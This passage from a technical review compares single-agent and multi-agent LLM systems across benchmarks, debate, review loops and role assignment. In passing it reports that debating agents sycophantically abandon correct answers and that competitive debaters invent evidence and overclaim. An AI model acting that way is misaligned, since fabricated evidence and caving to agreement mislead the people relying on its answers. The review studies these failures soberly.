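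To check the threshold, they compared each single agent with the best of the four teams on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Across eight models and two benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would do better or worse than the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, GPT-5 nano solved 5 per cent of the tasks alone and 35 per cent in its best team, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70 per cent alone and 55 per cent in its best team. The rule was wrong only for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the score rose from 65 per cent alone to 70 per cent in a decentralised team.

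This test is too easy to pass when the single agent is weak, because it counts only the best of four teams. GPT-5 mini solved 30 per cent of the command-line tasks alone, and its four teams solved 15, 20, 30 and 45 per cent. The case counts as a success for the rule because one team reached 45 per cent, although two teams did worse than the single agent. A builder who has to choose a structure in advance can't count on picking the best one. Over the nine cases below the threshold, 23 of the 36 team results were higher than the single agent's, six were equal and seven were lower. Centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams each beat the single agent in only five of the nine cases.

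The evidence is stronger above the threshold. In the seven cases where the single agent reached at least 45 per cent, 27 of the 28 team results were lower than the single agent's. Even the best of the four noisy team results was lower in six of the seven cases.

Chance produces part of this pattern. Suppose a single agent and a team would both solve 45 per cent of all possible tasks. On a sample of 20 tasks, the single agent might solve 11 by luck. That puts it above the threshold at 55 per cent, and the team will probably look worse. The team will probably look better if the single agent is unlucky and solves only seven, which puts it below the threshold at 35 per cent. The rule would appear to work even though using a team made no difference. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove more generally that random error alone produces a negative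 slope when a team's gain is regressed on the single agent's measured score. They avoid the problem by measuring each model's ability on different tasks from those used to measure the gain.

The rule also does not fully fit the benchmark averages. The single agent solved 62.9 per cent of office tasks, well above the threshold, but the decentralised team still did better. The single agent solved only 34.4 per cent of command-line tasks, but three of the four team structures did worse on average.

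### Which effects survive stricter statistics

Kim and colleagues corrected their regression in two ways. They treated the six benchmarks, rather than the 260 results, as the independent units, because results on the same benchmark share tasks and tools. They also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction to allow for some of the 19 tested effects looking significant by luck. The table gives the main p-values, where a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

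| Effect | Coefficient | Uncorrected | Benchmarks as units | Corrected for 19 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent's success rate | +0.250 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Success rate × number of agents | −0.236 | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | −0.096 | 0.002 | 0.205 | 0.026 |
| Number of tools | +0.166 | below 0.001 | 0.172 | below 0.001 |
| Error amplification × success rate | −0.080 | 0.022 | 0.030 | above 0.10 |

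Only the single agent's success rate passes both corrections. Kim and colleagues cite this as confirmation of the threshold, but the threshold depends on the interaction between success rate and number of agents, which fails both. The coefficient for success rate alone is positive, meaning that the systems in the experiment generally succeed more often where a single agent does, as one would expect if some benchmarks are easier than others. The interaction between success rate and error amplification, a measure of how mistakes spread, also suggests that teams do relatively worse as the single agent's success rate rises, but it passes only one correction.

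The location of the threshold is even less certain than its existence. The 0.040 in the calculation has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average single agent to 0.7 above it. Kim and colleagues also gave every run of a structure the same value for overhead, message density, redundancy, efficiency and error amplification, and the structure fixes the number of agents too. With six properties and only five structures, the data can't separate the effect of adding agents, which the 0.040 is meant to measure, from the effects of the other properties.

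The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*), describes the threshold more cautiously, as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

### Do more tools make teams worse?

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams are at a disadvantage on tasks with many tools. They base this on the negative coefficient for efficiency × number of tools, but a negative sign implies the opposite. They define efficiency as the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent. The single agent is the most efficient system, at 0.466, and the teams range from 0.234 for the independent structure to 0.074 for the hybrid. A negative coefficient means that as the number of tools grows, high efficiency goes with a lower predicted success rate. Other things equal,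 the single agent should therefore lose ground to teams on tasks with many tools.

Efficient systems have higher predicted success when there are few tools. In the formula, efficiency has a coefficient of −0.011 on its own and −0.096 in combination with the number of tools. When the number of tools is one standard deviation below average, raising efficiency by one standard deviation changes predicted success by −0.011 + 0.096 = +0.085. When the number of tools is one standard deviation above average, the change is −0.011 − 0.096 = −0.107.

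A different coefficient, for overhead × number of tools, would support the original reading that tools hurt teams if it were significantly negative, because teams have the most overhead. When the analysis covered four benchmarks, it was −0.162 and highly significant before correction. With all six, it shrank to −0.033 and was no longer significant (p = 0.211), so the claim now has weaker support.

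The success rates show no clear penalty for teams on tasks with many tools either. Workbench has 16 tools, the most of any benchmark, and the decentralised team beat the single agent there. Terminal-Bench has only two, and the centralised team did 19 per cent worse than the single agent. Kim and colleagues recommend a decentralised team for a task with 16 tools and a single-agent success rate of 63 per cent, which contradicts both their account of tools and their 45 per cent rule. The experiment can't establish the effect of tools in either direction, because it covers only six benchmarks and they differ in much more than their tools.

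### A test in customer service

In all six benchmarks, the system works without a user. Yang and Shi tested the 45 per cent rule in conversations with a user, using a benchmark in which an agent handles requests to an airline, a shop or a telephone company under a written policy, and another model plays the customer. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. The team was centralised: an orchestrator talked to the customer, one agent read and changed the database, and another advised on policy. The whole team shared a limit on the tokens it could write, set at four times what a fairly long single-agent conversation used.

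The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the basic checks for a working system, and tied in the other. The rule correctly predicted losses in the ten combinations clearly above the threshold. It wrongly predicted gains in the two clearly below it, both in the telephone domain, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 34.0 per cent alone to 12.0 in the team and GPT-5 nano fell from 32.7 to 19.3. Without the token limit, the Gemini team matched the single agent at 5.5 times its typical token use, while the GPT-5 nano team was still 10 points behind.

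Yang and Shi then had one agent do the team's planning and reviewing in a single context, under the same limit. It scored 36.0 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 27.3 with GPT-5 nano, well above the team. The main problem was therefore dividing the work, not planning and reviewing. Little of the work can be divided because the customer reveals information one turn at a time and the next step depends on the reply, which makes customer service more like crafting a wall than researching a merger.

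The result is stronger evidence against this particular team than against teams in general. The orchestrator never saw the definitions of the tools that the database agent used, and only a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as issued. In a small trial, showing it the definitions raised the share to 72 per cent, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this fix. Two combinations are also weak evidence for rejecting a rule. Yang and Shi's attempt to measure whether a team's gain shrinks as the single agent improves was inconclusive, with an estimated slope of −0.41 and a confidence interval from −1.51 to +0.68.

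### Diagnosing rare diseases

A medical study gives a useful comparison, because its task involves no tools and no hidden information. Almasoud (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, gave GPT-5.1 descriptions of 302 real patients with rare diseases in 33 categories. Each description contained the history, examination and first test results, and the system had to name the disease. Almasoud compared a single agent with three teams:

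- **Hierarchical:** a resident lists three possible diagnoses, a senior resident cuts the list to two, and an attending physician picks one.
- **Collaborative:** a pathologist, an internist and a radiologist assess the case separately, and a chairman combines their opinions.
- **Adversarial:** one agent proposes a diagnosis, a critic must find evidence against it, the first agent replies, and a judge decides.

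The hierarchical team is a chain with no orchestrator. The collaborative team resembles the independent structure, except that its chairman weighs the opinions instead of just joining them. GPT-5.1 also scored the answers, giving 10 points for the right disease, 5 for a closely related one and 0 for a wrong answer.

| Structure | Score, % of maximum | Correct diagnosis appeared during the discussion, % |
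|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 48.5 | – |
| Hierarchical | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Collaborative | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial | 27.3 | 44.0 |

The best team scored 1.5 points higher than the single agent, equivalent to four or five more correct diagnoses out of 302. The teams also used far more tokens, and Almasoud doubts that so small a gain justifies the extra tokens for general screening. The result agrees with Kim and colleagues that dividing the work adds little when a team has nothing to look up and every agent reads the same case. It also fits their rule that teams bring no gain once a single agent scores above about 45 per cent, as this one did by a small margin. The match with the rule is loose, because the medical score includes half marks and is not a success rate.

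The adversarial team shows that a bad structure can lower performance more than a good one raises it. Its agents mentioned the correct diagnosis in 44.0 per cent of cases, but the final score was only 27.3. The critic had to object however strong the diagnosis was, and the judge often accepted the objection. The damage was greatest on the easiest cases. In allergic diseases, the single agent scored 10 out of 10 and the adversarial team scored 4, although a perfect score could only go down. Kim and colleagues likewise found that teams lost the most where the single agent was already good.

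Almasoud also suggests choosing a structure by type of disease. The collaborative team scored 5.00 out of 10 on respiratory diseases, against 1.43 for the single agent and 0.71 for the hierarchical team. But the 302 cases are spread over 33 categories, an average of about nine each, so a few different answers would reverse many of these rankings. The hierarchical team scored lower than the single agent on cancers (2.50 against 4.17) and higher on skin diseases (5.00 against 2.73), with no obvious medical reason for either result. A hospital that wanted to assign structures by disease would need many more cases in each category, and a second run to check whether the same structures still scored highest.

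## Does it help agents to debate, or to review each other's work?

Agents that debate usually answer better than a single agent that answers once. In most studies, though, a vote over the same number of separate answers does as well and uses less compute. Review helps most when the reviewer has information the author lacked, for example because it ran a test or is a different model.

### How a debate runs

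Most studies of debate use the procedure that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, or a close variant, in which agents first answer alone and then revise their answers in one or more debate rounds. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe a version in which each agent sees its own previous answer as well as the others', and the most common answer after the last round becomes the final answer. In the debate rounds, agents receive a short prompt containing the other answers, labelled as solutions "from other agents", and an instruction to give an updated answer, with no guidance on how far to trust the others.

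The table shows how debate can go well or badly, using two invented debates on a school mathematics problem that Wynn and colleagues used. One party venue charges $200 plus $5 per guest for food, and another charges $25 per guest with food included. The costs are equal when 200 + 5x = 25x, so the answer is 10 guests. An agent that forgets the $5 food charge will calculate 200/25 = 8.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Vote |
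|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate 1, opening round | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Debate 1, after one exchange | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Debate 2, opening round | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Debate 2, after one exchange | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the first debate, A and B read C's line about the food, notice that they left it out, and correct the majority's wrong answer. In the second, B reads C's shorter calculation, decides that the $200 must already include the food, and abandons a right answer, which changes the vote from right to wrong.

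### Debate against voting

Whether debate is worthwhile depends on which of these two outcomes is more common, and on how well the same amount of computation would do without any exchange. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* measured both with 23 open models from eleven vendors, ranging from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. It used small models because they still make enough mistakes for an improvement to show. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, counting the opening one, and the control was nine separate answers from the same model. Four of the tasks had 100 questions each, and the fifth was to write biographies of 40 people. The table gives percentages averaged over the 23 models.

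| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies (share of checkable claims that are true) | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three question sets where the models had room to improve. It tied with a vote over nine answers on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and lost to it by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA. Debate also took 1.6 times as long as the vote and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. In the biography task, where three other models checked each claim against a reference article, nine separate drafts scored nine points higher than debate. Part of that lead comes from the scoring, which pooled the claims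 from all nine drafts and so diluted the effect of any unusually bad draft.

Debate did no better than the vote on harder questions either. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, debate scored 54.3 per cent and the vote 54.9 when reasoning was capped at 40,960 tokens. Debate had at first seemed to lead by 3.2 points because the software mistakenly capped the reasoning of eight models at 4,096 tokens. The lower cap cut off many separate answers in mid-derivation, while debaters in later rounds could start from a peer's conclusion. Debate typically generated only 0.6 times as many tokens as the vote on these questions, because agents that had read a peer's solution finished sooner.

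Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* varied the number of rounds for ten teams of three different models. Average accuracy rose from 84.6 per cent when the agents voted without any exchange to 87.2 per cent after one exchange, then stayed between 87.0 and 87.5 per cent up to the fifth round. Going from two rounds to five raised the number of answers from six to fifteen and lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 81.0 to 78.6 per cent.

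In these experiments, debating agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 per cent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0 per cent. Voting still performs about as well because it benefits from independent errors, and agents that have read each other's work no longer make independent errors. By the formula in *PACE*, three answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones. Debate has to raise the accuracy of each answer enough to make up for this loss of independence.

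*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) shows that the accuracy of individual agents and the accuracy of their vote can change in different ways. Five agents answered 4,900 questions, then tried again on the 1,040 where they disagreed, under one of three conditions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| What each agent saw before its second attempt | Individual accuracy on the disputed questions | Vote on all questions |
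|---|---|---|
| Opening answers, before the second attempt | 36.9 | 76.22 |
| Only its own answer (self-reflection) | 42.2 | 77.35 |
| The others' answers, without their reasoning | 44.5 | 77.18 |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 45.9 | 77.35 |

Full debate raised the accuracy of individual agents most, but the agents' vote was no more accurate after debate than after self-reflection. Compared with self-reflection, debate corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57 per cent more tokens. This is probably because debate often persuades a mistaken agent to adopt the answer that most of the others already hold, which raises individual accuracy but doesn't change the vote.

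*Think More or Read More?* (2026) also finds that voting does at least as well as debate. Unlike Tran and Kiela, it finds that debating groups beat a single agent that writes one long answer with the same number of generated tokens. Both results may hold in their own settings, since Tran and Kiela counted only thinking tokens and used multi-hop questions. The lead over a single long answer is not strong evidence for debate, because a group that only votes has the same advantage.

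### Why debate can make answers worse

Wynn and colleagues found that debate often lowered accuracy, even though it used three times as many answers as a vote without debate. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the weakest of the three models. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three question sets, and the researchers repeated this five times with different samples. They compared the vote on the agents' opening answers with the vote after two rounds of debate. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after debate for five of the ten groups.

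| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each model | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. The standard errors are about one to four points, so many of the small changes could be chance, but the drops of eight and twelve points are too large for that. Debate did the least harm on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, where six of the ten groups improved. This fits the party example, since an agent can check arithmetic itself but has little to check in an argument about which everyday phrase fits best.

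Agents in these debates switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. One possible explanation is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever one is talking to, which language models may learn from training on human approval. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter it by telling the agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, an idea taken from surveys in which small cash rewards made people's answers to political questions less partisan. The prompt didn't reduce switches from right to wrong, and in many cases it increased them.

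*Beyond Symmetric Agents* found the opposite balance, with helpful changes nearly twice as common as harmful ones. Its models were mostly newer, and it took its prompt more directly from Du and colleagues, but no experiment has tested either difference on its own. The safest reading is that debate can help or hurt, so builders should compare the vote before and after the exchange on their own task.

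### Changing what the debaters aim for

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that debate's failures stem from what the agents are asked to do. They distinguish competitive debate, where two agents defend opposite answers before a judge, from consensus-seeking debate, where agents revise their answers until they agree, as in the procedure of Du and colleagues.

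Their argument uses a judge who must decide whether a statement is true. Call the truth Y, the debaters' initial information X₀ and their messages M. The messages can help an ideal judge only if they carry information about Y beyond what X₀ already contains:

I(Y; M | X₀) > 0

In competitive debate, each debater's reward depends only on the judge's verdict. One stable outcome, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, is that each debater argues the same way whatever the truth is. The judge then learns nothing and errs as often as with no debate, so competition alone can't guarantee an improvement. In consensus-seeking debate, the agents drop their disagreements, and the judge loses any information those disagreements contained. Chen and colleagues instead propose collaborative debate, which rewards each agent for the information its message adds about the truth. They prove that the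 judge's error rate is no higher in collaborative debate than in consensus-seeking debate, and no higher in consensus-seeking debate than in competitive debate.

The ranking is weaker than it looks, partly because the definitions measure competitive debate by its worst stable outcome and the other two by their best, which favours the other two. Also, prompting an agent to be informative doesn't give it the reward that the theorem assumes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found competitive debate informative in some settings, and that their theorem shows only that it isn't guaranteed to be informative.

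Their experiments support the claim better. The task was to detect mistakes in GPT-4's answers, such as claims that the supplied evidence doesn't support. In the collaborative version, agents add missing points, concede correct ones, state their confidence, and list possible flaws in their own arguments. They must also quote their evidence, and the software checks that the quotations match the source exactly. If the two agents agree at the start, they don't debate.

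The score is F2, which combines precision P (the share of flagged answers that really contain a mistake) with recall R (the share of mistakes that the system flags). It gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5PR/(4P + R)

The table gives the average F2 over ten runs, in per cent. The first model in each pair also acts as the judge.

| Debaters | Better agent alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
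|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate scored 10 to 38 points below the better agent working alone. Chen and colleagues found that the competing debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, which is a plausible reason why Almasoud's adversarial team did so badly at diagnosis. Collaborative debate beat the better agent by 2.1 to 2.6 points in three of the four pairings, but lost by 1.5 points when GPT-4o-mini worked with the much weaker Mistral Small. Collaborative debate led consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points, so avoiding competition mattered far more than choosing between these two cooperative forms.

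The gain held up when Chen and colleagues gave single agents the same token budget. At about 14,700 tokens per item, collaborative debate beat a vote over 14 samples from either model. It also beat a vote over samples from both models, which levelled off at about 82. The two models tended to make different mistakes, so their exchanges could add useful information. A judge that always sided with the correct model would have removed between 18 and 77 per cent of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task.

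Outside error detection, the evidence for the collaborative version is thin. With two small models and 16 calls per question, it scored 90.6 per cent on GSM8K, against 90.8 for the better model alone. It solved six of 30 competition mathematics problems, against four for the better model, but only three with budgets of four or eight calls. The reply therefore shows that badly designed incentives cause the worst failures of debate and that two different models can gain a little by pooling evidence, but not that debate beats voting on ordinary questions.

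### A case where debate beat a vote

Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, report that debate was more accurate than a majority vote using the same number of calls. The task was to use a product's photograph and title to infer an attribute that its listing doesn't state, such as the neckline of a dress. They tested 1,610 products in five categories. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for five rounds, using ten calls, and the control was a majority vote over ten separate runs. The reported accuracy was 85.68 per cent for a single run, 86.69 for the vote and 87.91 for debate.

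The last figure overstates the result. Huang and Caragea also list accuracy after each number of rounds, and the 87.91 matches the best round in each product category, which differs from category to category. A builder could not know the best round in advance. After five rounds, the overall accuracy in that list is 86.83, just 0.14 points above the vote, or about two products. (The category figures for the same row average to 87.21, so one of the listed numbers is probably wrong.)

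After a single exchange, two agents scored 87.42 per cent with four calls in total, 0.7 points above the vote with ten calls. This is modest evidence, because the lead amounts to about twelve products and Huang and Caragea found the best number of rounds by trying several. It does agree with the finding that one exchange is enough. From the third round on, more answers got worse than improved, and adding a third, fourth or fifth agent lowered accuracy. When GPT-4o debated the weaker Llama 3.2 11B, the Llama agent improved and the GPT-4o agent often got worse.

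### What most debates have in common

The results so far come mostly from one kind of debate. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies, which they found through searches up to July 2025. Between them the studies describe 151 debate designs. The field has settled on a narrow pattern:

- The links between agents stay fixed throughout the debate.
- Every agent reads every other agent.
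- Agents pass on their messages word for word.
- Memory lasts only for the debate.
- A vote decides the result.

Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers adopted this pattern by convention, not because it did better in comparisons. Few designs depart from it, for instance by letting agents hear from only some of their peers, passing on summaries, or changing who talks to whom during the debate. A debate also involves about a dozen interacting design decisions, and many papers don't report all of them, so it is hard to say why studies disagree. For example, Wynn and colleagues and *Beyond Symmetric Agents* disagree about whether agents change their answers for the better.

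### When a critic has something to go on

Motger and colleagues don't count one-way feedback as debate. In iterative refinement, one agent produces work, another criticises or tests it, and the first revises it. This repeats until the critic accepts the work or the system reaches a limit. The agents don't propose rival answers, so the method suits work such as code and documents, where there is no single answer to vote on. A single agent can also play both parts, which researchers call self-refinement.

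The value of a review loop depends on what information the critic has. Suppose an agent writes a function that returns the last day of a month but forgets leap years. A second copy of the same model has the same habits and may well approve the code. If the critic runs the function on February 2028 and gets 28 instead of 29, it has information that neither agent had before. In Ao and colleagues' terms, rereading can only make better use of existing information, while running the code adds new information. Tests, error messages and automatic code checkers all add information in this way, which is why MetaGPT's engineer runs its code before repairing it.

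Debate and review tend to bring only small gains when they add no new information. *Think More or Read More?* tested self-refinement over one to three rounds and found an optimal number of rounds mainly for models of middling ability, which make mistakes they can correct. Even those models improved little for the extra tokens they used.

### Reviewing software designs

Kanamarlapudi and K (2026), in *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement*, compared review loops on work that has no tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote architecture documents for eight systems, from a link shortener to a collaborative editor. The experiment varied whether one agent had authority over the design or several shared it, whether agents had the same role or specialised ones, and whether they cooperated or acted as adversaries. Kanamarlapudi and K derived twelve workflows from the eight combinations and ran each one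 five times per system, which makes 480 runs, although the paper states 520.

GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every design from 1 to 5 on twelve criteria. The table gives the weighted average, in which each Claude model counts twice.

| Workflow | Score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| A "principal architect" demands rewrites, up to five rounds | 4.637 | $0.43 |
| A different model reviews the design | 4.606 | $0.27 |
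| Three agents take turns to lead | 4.596 | $0.54 |
| Three specialists review the design | 4.552 | $0.18 |
| One design, no review | 4.514 | $0.08 |
| One agent refines its own design over three rounds | 4.503 | $0.33 |
| The same model reviews the design | 4.493 | $0.42 |
| A reviewer accepts or rejects the design | 4.431 | $0.20 |
| Agents debate and a judge combines their positions | 4.353 | $0.15 |
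| Three separate designs, merged in one of three ways | 3.655 to 4.326 | $0.33 to $0.34 |

Self-refinement and review by the same model cost four to five times as much as a single attempt and did no better. Replacing the reviewer with GPT-OSS 120B, a model from another company, raised the score by a statistically clear 0.113 over same-model review. The outside reviewer found gaps that Gemini tended to leave, such as being vague about what happens when two users change the same data at once.

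The three crossed choices explain less than the details of each workflow. An adversarial reviewer that could only accept or reject did no better than a cooperative one of the same model (4.431 against 4.493, a difference that could be chance). After a rejection, the designer patched its document, which often shrank. The architect also acted as an adversary, but the designer's instructions in that workflow were "Do NOT patch your previous design" and to start rejected sections afresh. That workflow got the highest score, though the two workflows also differ in their number of rounds, so the wording may not be the only cause. Specialised roles helped slightly, by about 0.06 points over same-model review. The effect of sharing authority can't be judged separately, because the team with rotating leaders also included a second model.

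Merging designs was the clearest failure. The agent that combined three designs read about 25,000 tokens and wrote only 4,200 to 5,200, so whole sections disappeared. One merged document was shorter than any of the three it came from. Merging accounts for most of the apparent importance of the choice of workflow, which explains 64 per cent of the variation in scores across all twelve workflows but only 14.5 per cent when the three that merge are excluded.

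The best workflow beat a single unreviewed design by only 0.12 points on a five-point scale, as scored by other language models. The paper says all three judges agree that the rewriting architect is best, but in its table only Opus ranks it first. Sonnet and GPT-OSS both rank review by a different model higher. GPT-OSS was also the reviewer in that workflow, which may have biased its score, but that wouldn't explain Sonnet's ranking. No human engineer checked the designs and nobody built the systems, so the experiment can't show whether the higher-scoring designs would work better.

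### From one agent to seven at the command line

Software that runs gives a critic much more to go on. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested review loops on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark that Kim and colleagues also used. Each task comes with hidden automatic tests that decide whether the system has solved it. They compared four systems:

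- **One agent**, which does everything.
- **Three agents:** a solver does the task, a tester checks the result and may send it back, and a summariser reports.
- **Five agents, three loops:** an explorer first studies the environment, and an approver after the tester may also send work back.
- **Seven agents, five loops:** planning becomes a separate job from solving, and a refiner repairs faults that the tester finds.

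Each agent passes on only a summary of its work and chooses which permitted agent acts next. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | One agent | Three agents | Five agents | Seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 29.6 | 34.1 | 34.8 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 9.7 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

With GPT-5 mini, adding a tester raised the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, or about four tasks out of 89. Two more agents and two more loops added less than one task. With the weaker GPT-5 nano, no system differed much from the single agent. The gain with GPT-5 mini was smaller when measured by the average share of tests passed, which was 51.4 per cent for one agent, 53.0 for three and 54.3 for five. The teams therefore seem to have helped mainly by finishing tasks that the single agent had nearly solved.

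The seven-agent system did worse partly because it ran out of time. With GPT-5 mini, the number of tasks per run that hit the benchmark's time limit rose from about 3 with one agent to 50 with seven. A builder without a time limit might see a smaller decline, but would still pay for the extra tokens. Systems of three, five and seven agents wrote about 100%, 140% and 320% more tokens than the single agent.

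Sander and colleagues did not give the single agent that larger budget, so some of the gain could come from extra computation. They also ran the strongest model, GPT-5.3-Codex, only in the five-agent system. It solved 71.5 per cent of tasks, in the middle of the range for systems built on that model, so this result provides no evidence that the loops helped a strong model.

The agents often didn't use the loops. With GPT-5 mini, the tester never sent work back in 72 per cent of the three-agent runs, and 70 per cent of the five-agent runs used no loop. The approver returned work in only 19 of 257 runs. Sander and colleagues suspect that each agent accepts the previous agent's reading of the task, so the tester checks whether the solver did what it set out to do, not whether that was the right thing to do.

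They recommend telling testers to look actively for faults, but did not try this themselves. Similar instructions have had opposite effects elsewhere. The architect that demanded rewrites produced the highest-scoring software designs, while the critic in Almasoud's diagnosis experiment, which had to object to every proposal, made the diagnoses much worse. A tester at the command line can at least run the program to check its objection.

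## Should agents be assigned their tasks, or decide for themselves when to act?

Agents choose their own work well when they can see what the others have finished, or when the job consists of many separate pieces. Otherwise, they tend to duplicate or overwrite each other's work, and someone needs to assign the tasks. Letting agents choose their own roles seems to add little by itself, although a large experiment from March 2026 reported a sizeable gain from it.

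### Degrees of proactivity

The table shows rising degrees of proactivity, with the filings agent from the merger team as the example.

| What the agent decides | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it acts only when called | It looks up the one filing that the orchestrator names |
| Whether to answer a request | The orchestrator asks everyone for news of regulators, and the agent offers what it has |
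| Its role, or whether to take part at all | It sees that nobody has looked at tax and does so, or it stays out |
| When to speak | It warns the news agent, unasked, that a date is wrong |
| What to do next | It picks an open question from a shared list, with no orchestrator |

An agent can have one of these freedoms without the others. MetaGPT's engineer, for instance, starts work by itself once the design documents arrive, but it can't switch to the architect's role.

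*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that decide for themselves whether to answer a request. The task was to find the files relevant to a question in a large, loosely organised collection and write a program that uses them to answer it. Each helper agent studied one group of files in advance. The main agent then posted requests on a shared board without addressing a particular helper, and each helper judged whether its files were relevant. Helpers replied on a separate board that only the main agent could read, so they didn't influence each other.

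This system solved 13 to 57 per cent more problems, in relative terms, than the best alternative on each test. The alternatives included an orchestrator that assigned requests to particular helpers. Salemi and colleagues explain that such an orchestrator has to know what each helper knows, which is unrealistic with thousands of files. Some of the gain may simply come from more agents checking their files for each request, since a posted request reaches every helper.

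### Four ways to hand out roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) argues more broadly for letting agents organise themselves. The tasks were invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. The table describes four procedures and gives their quality scores. The pilot used eight copies of GPT-4.1-mini, and the later test used 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

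| Procedure | How agents get their roles | What an agent can see of the others | Pilot | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns every role, then the others work in parallel | Only the coordinator's plan | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | In a fixed order, each agent picks a role or stays out | All the finished work of earlier agents | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce a role, then all make a final choice | The roles the others announced | 0.510 | – |
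| Shared | All agents choose at the same moment | The roles agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

Another language model judged the results, giving one to four points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The score is the total divided by 16. In the later test, Sequential received 14 points and Coordinator about 12.3, which is the 14 per cent lead that Dochkina reports. The 44 per cent lead over Shared comes from the pilot, where Sequential received about 11.6 points and Shared about 8.

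The evidence doesn't support Dochkina's claim that the choice of procedure explains 44 per cent of the variation in quality among strong models. The figure is the ratio of two averages, not a share of variation, and it comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model released in 2025. Dochkina gives no Broadcast or Shared scores for the stronger models. The lead over Coordinator is better established, because it was 13 per cent in the pilot and 12 to 14 per cent for each of three newer models.

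### Is freedom the cause?

Sequential's lead over Coordinator could come from either of two differences. Sequential agents choose their own roles, and they read everything earlier agents have finished, while agents under a coordinator work in parallel and never see each other's results.

The other two procedures, Broadcast and Shared, suggest that freedom to choose roles is the less important factor. Agents choose their own roles under both, yet both scored about 20 per cent below Coordinator. Dochkina's explanation is that finished work guides agents better than announcements, old records or one agent's plan. Even so, the paper recommends giving agents "a mission, a protocol, and a capable model" and no assigned role.

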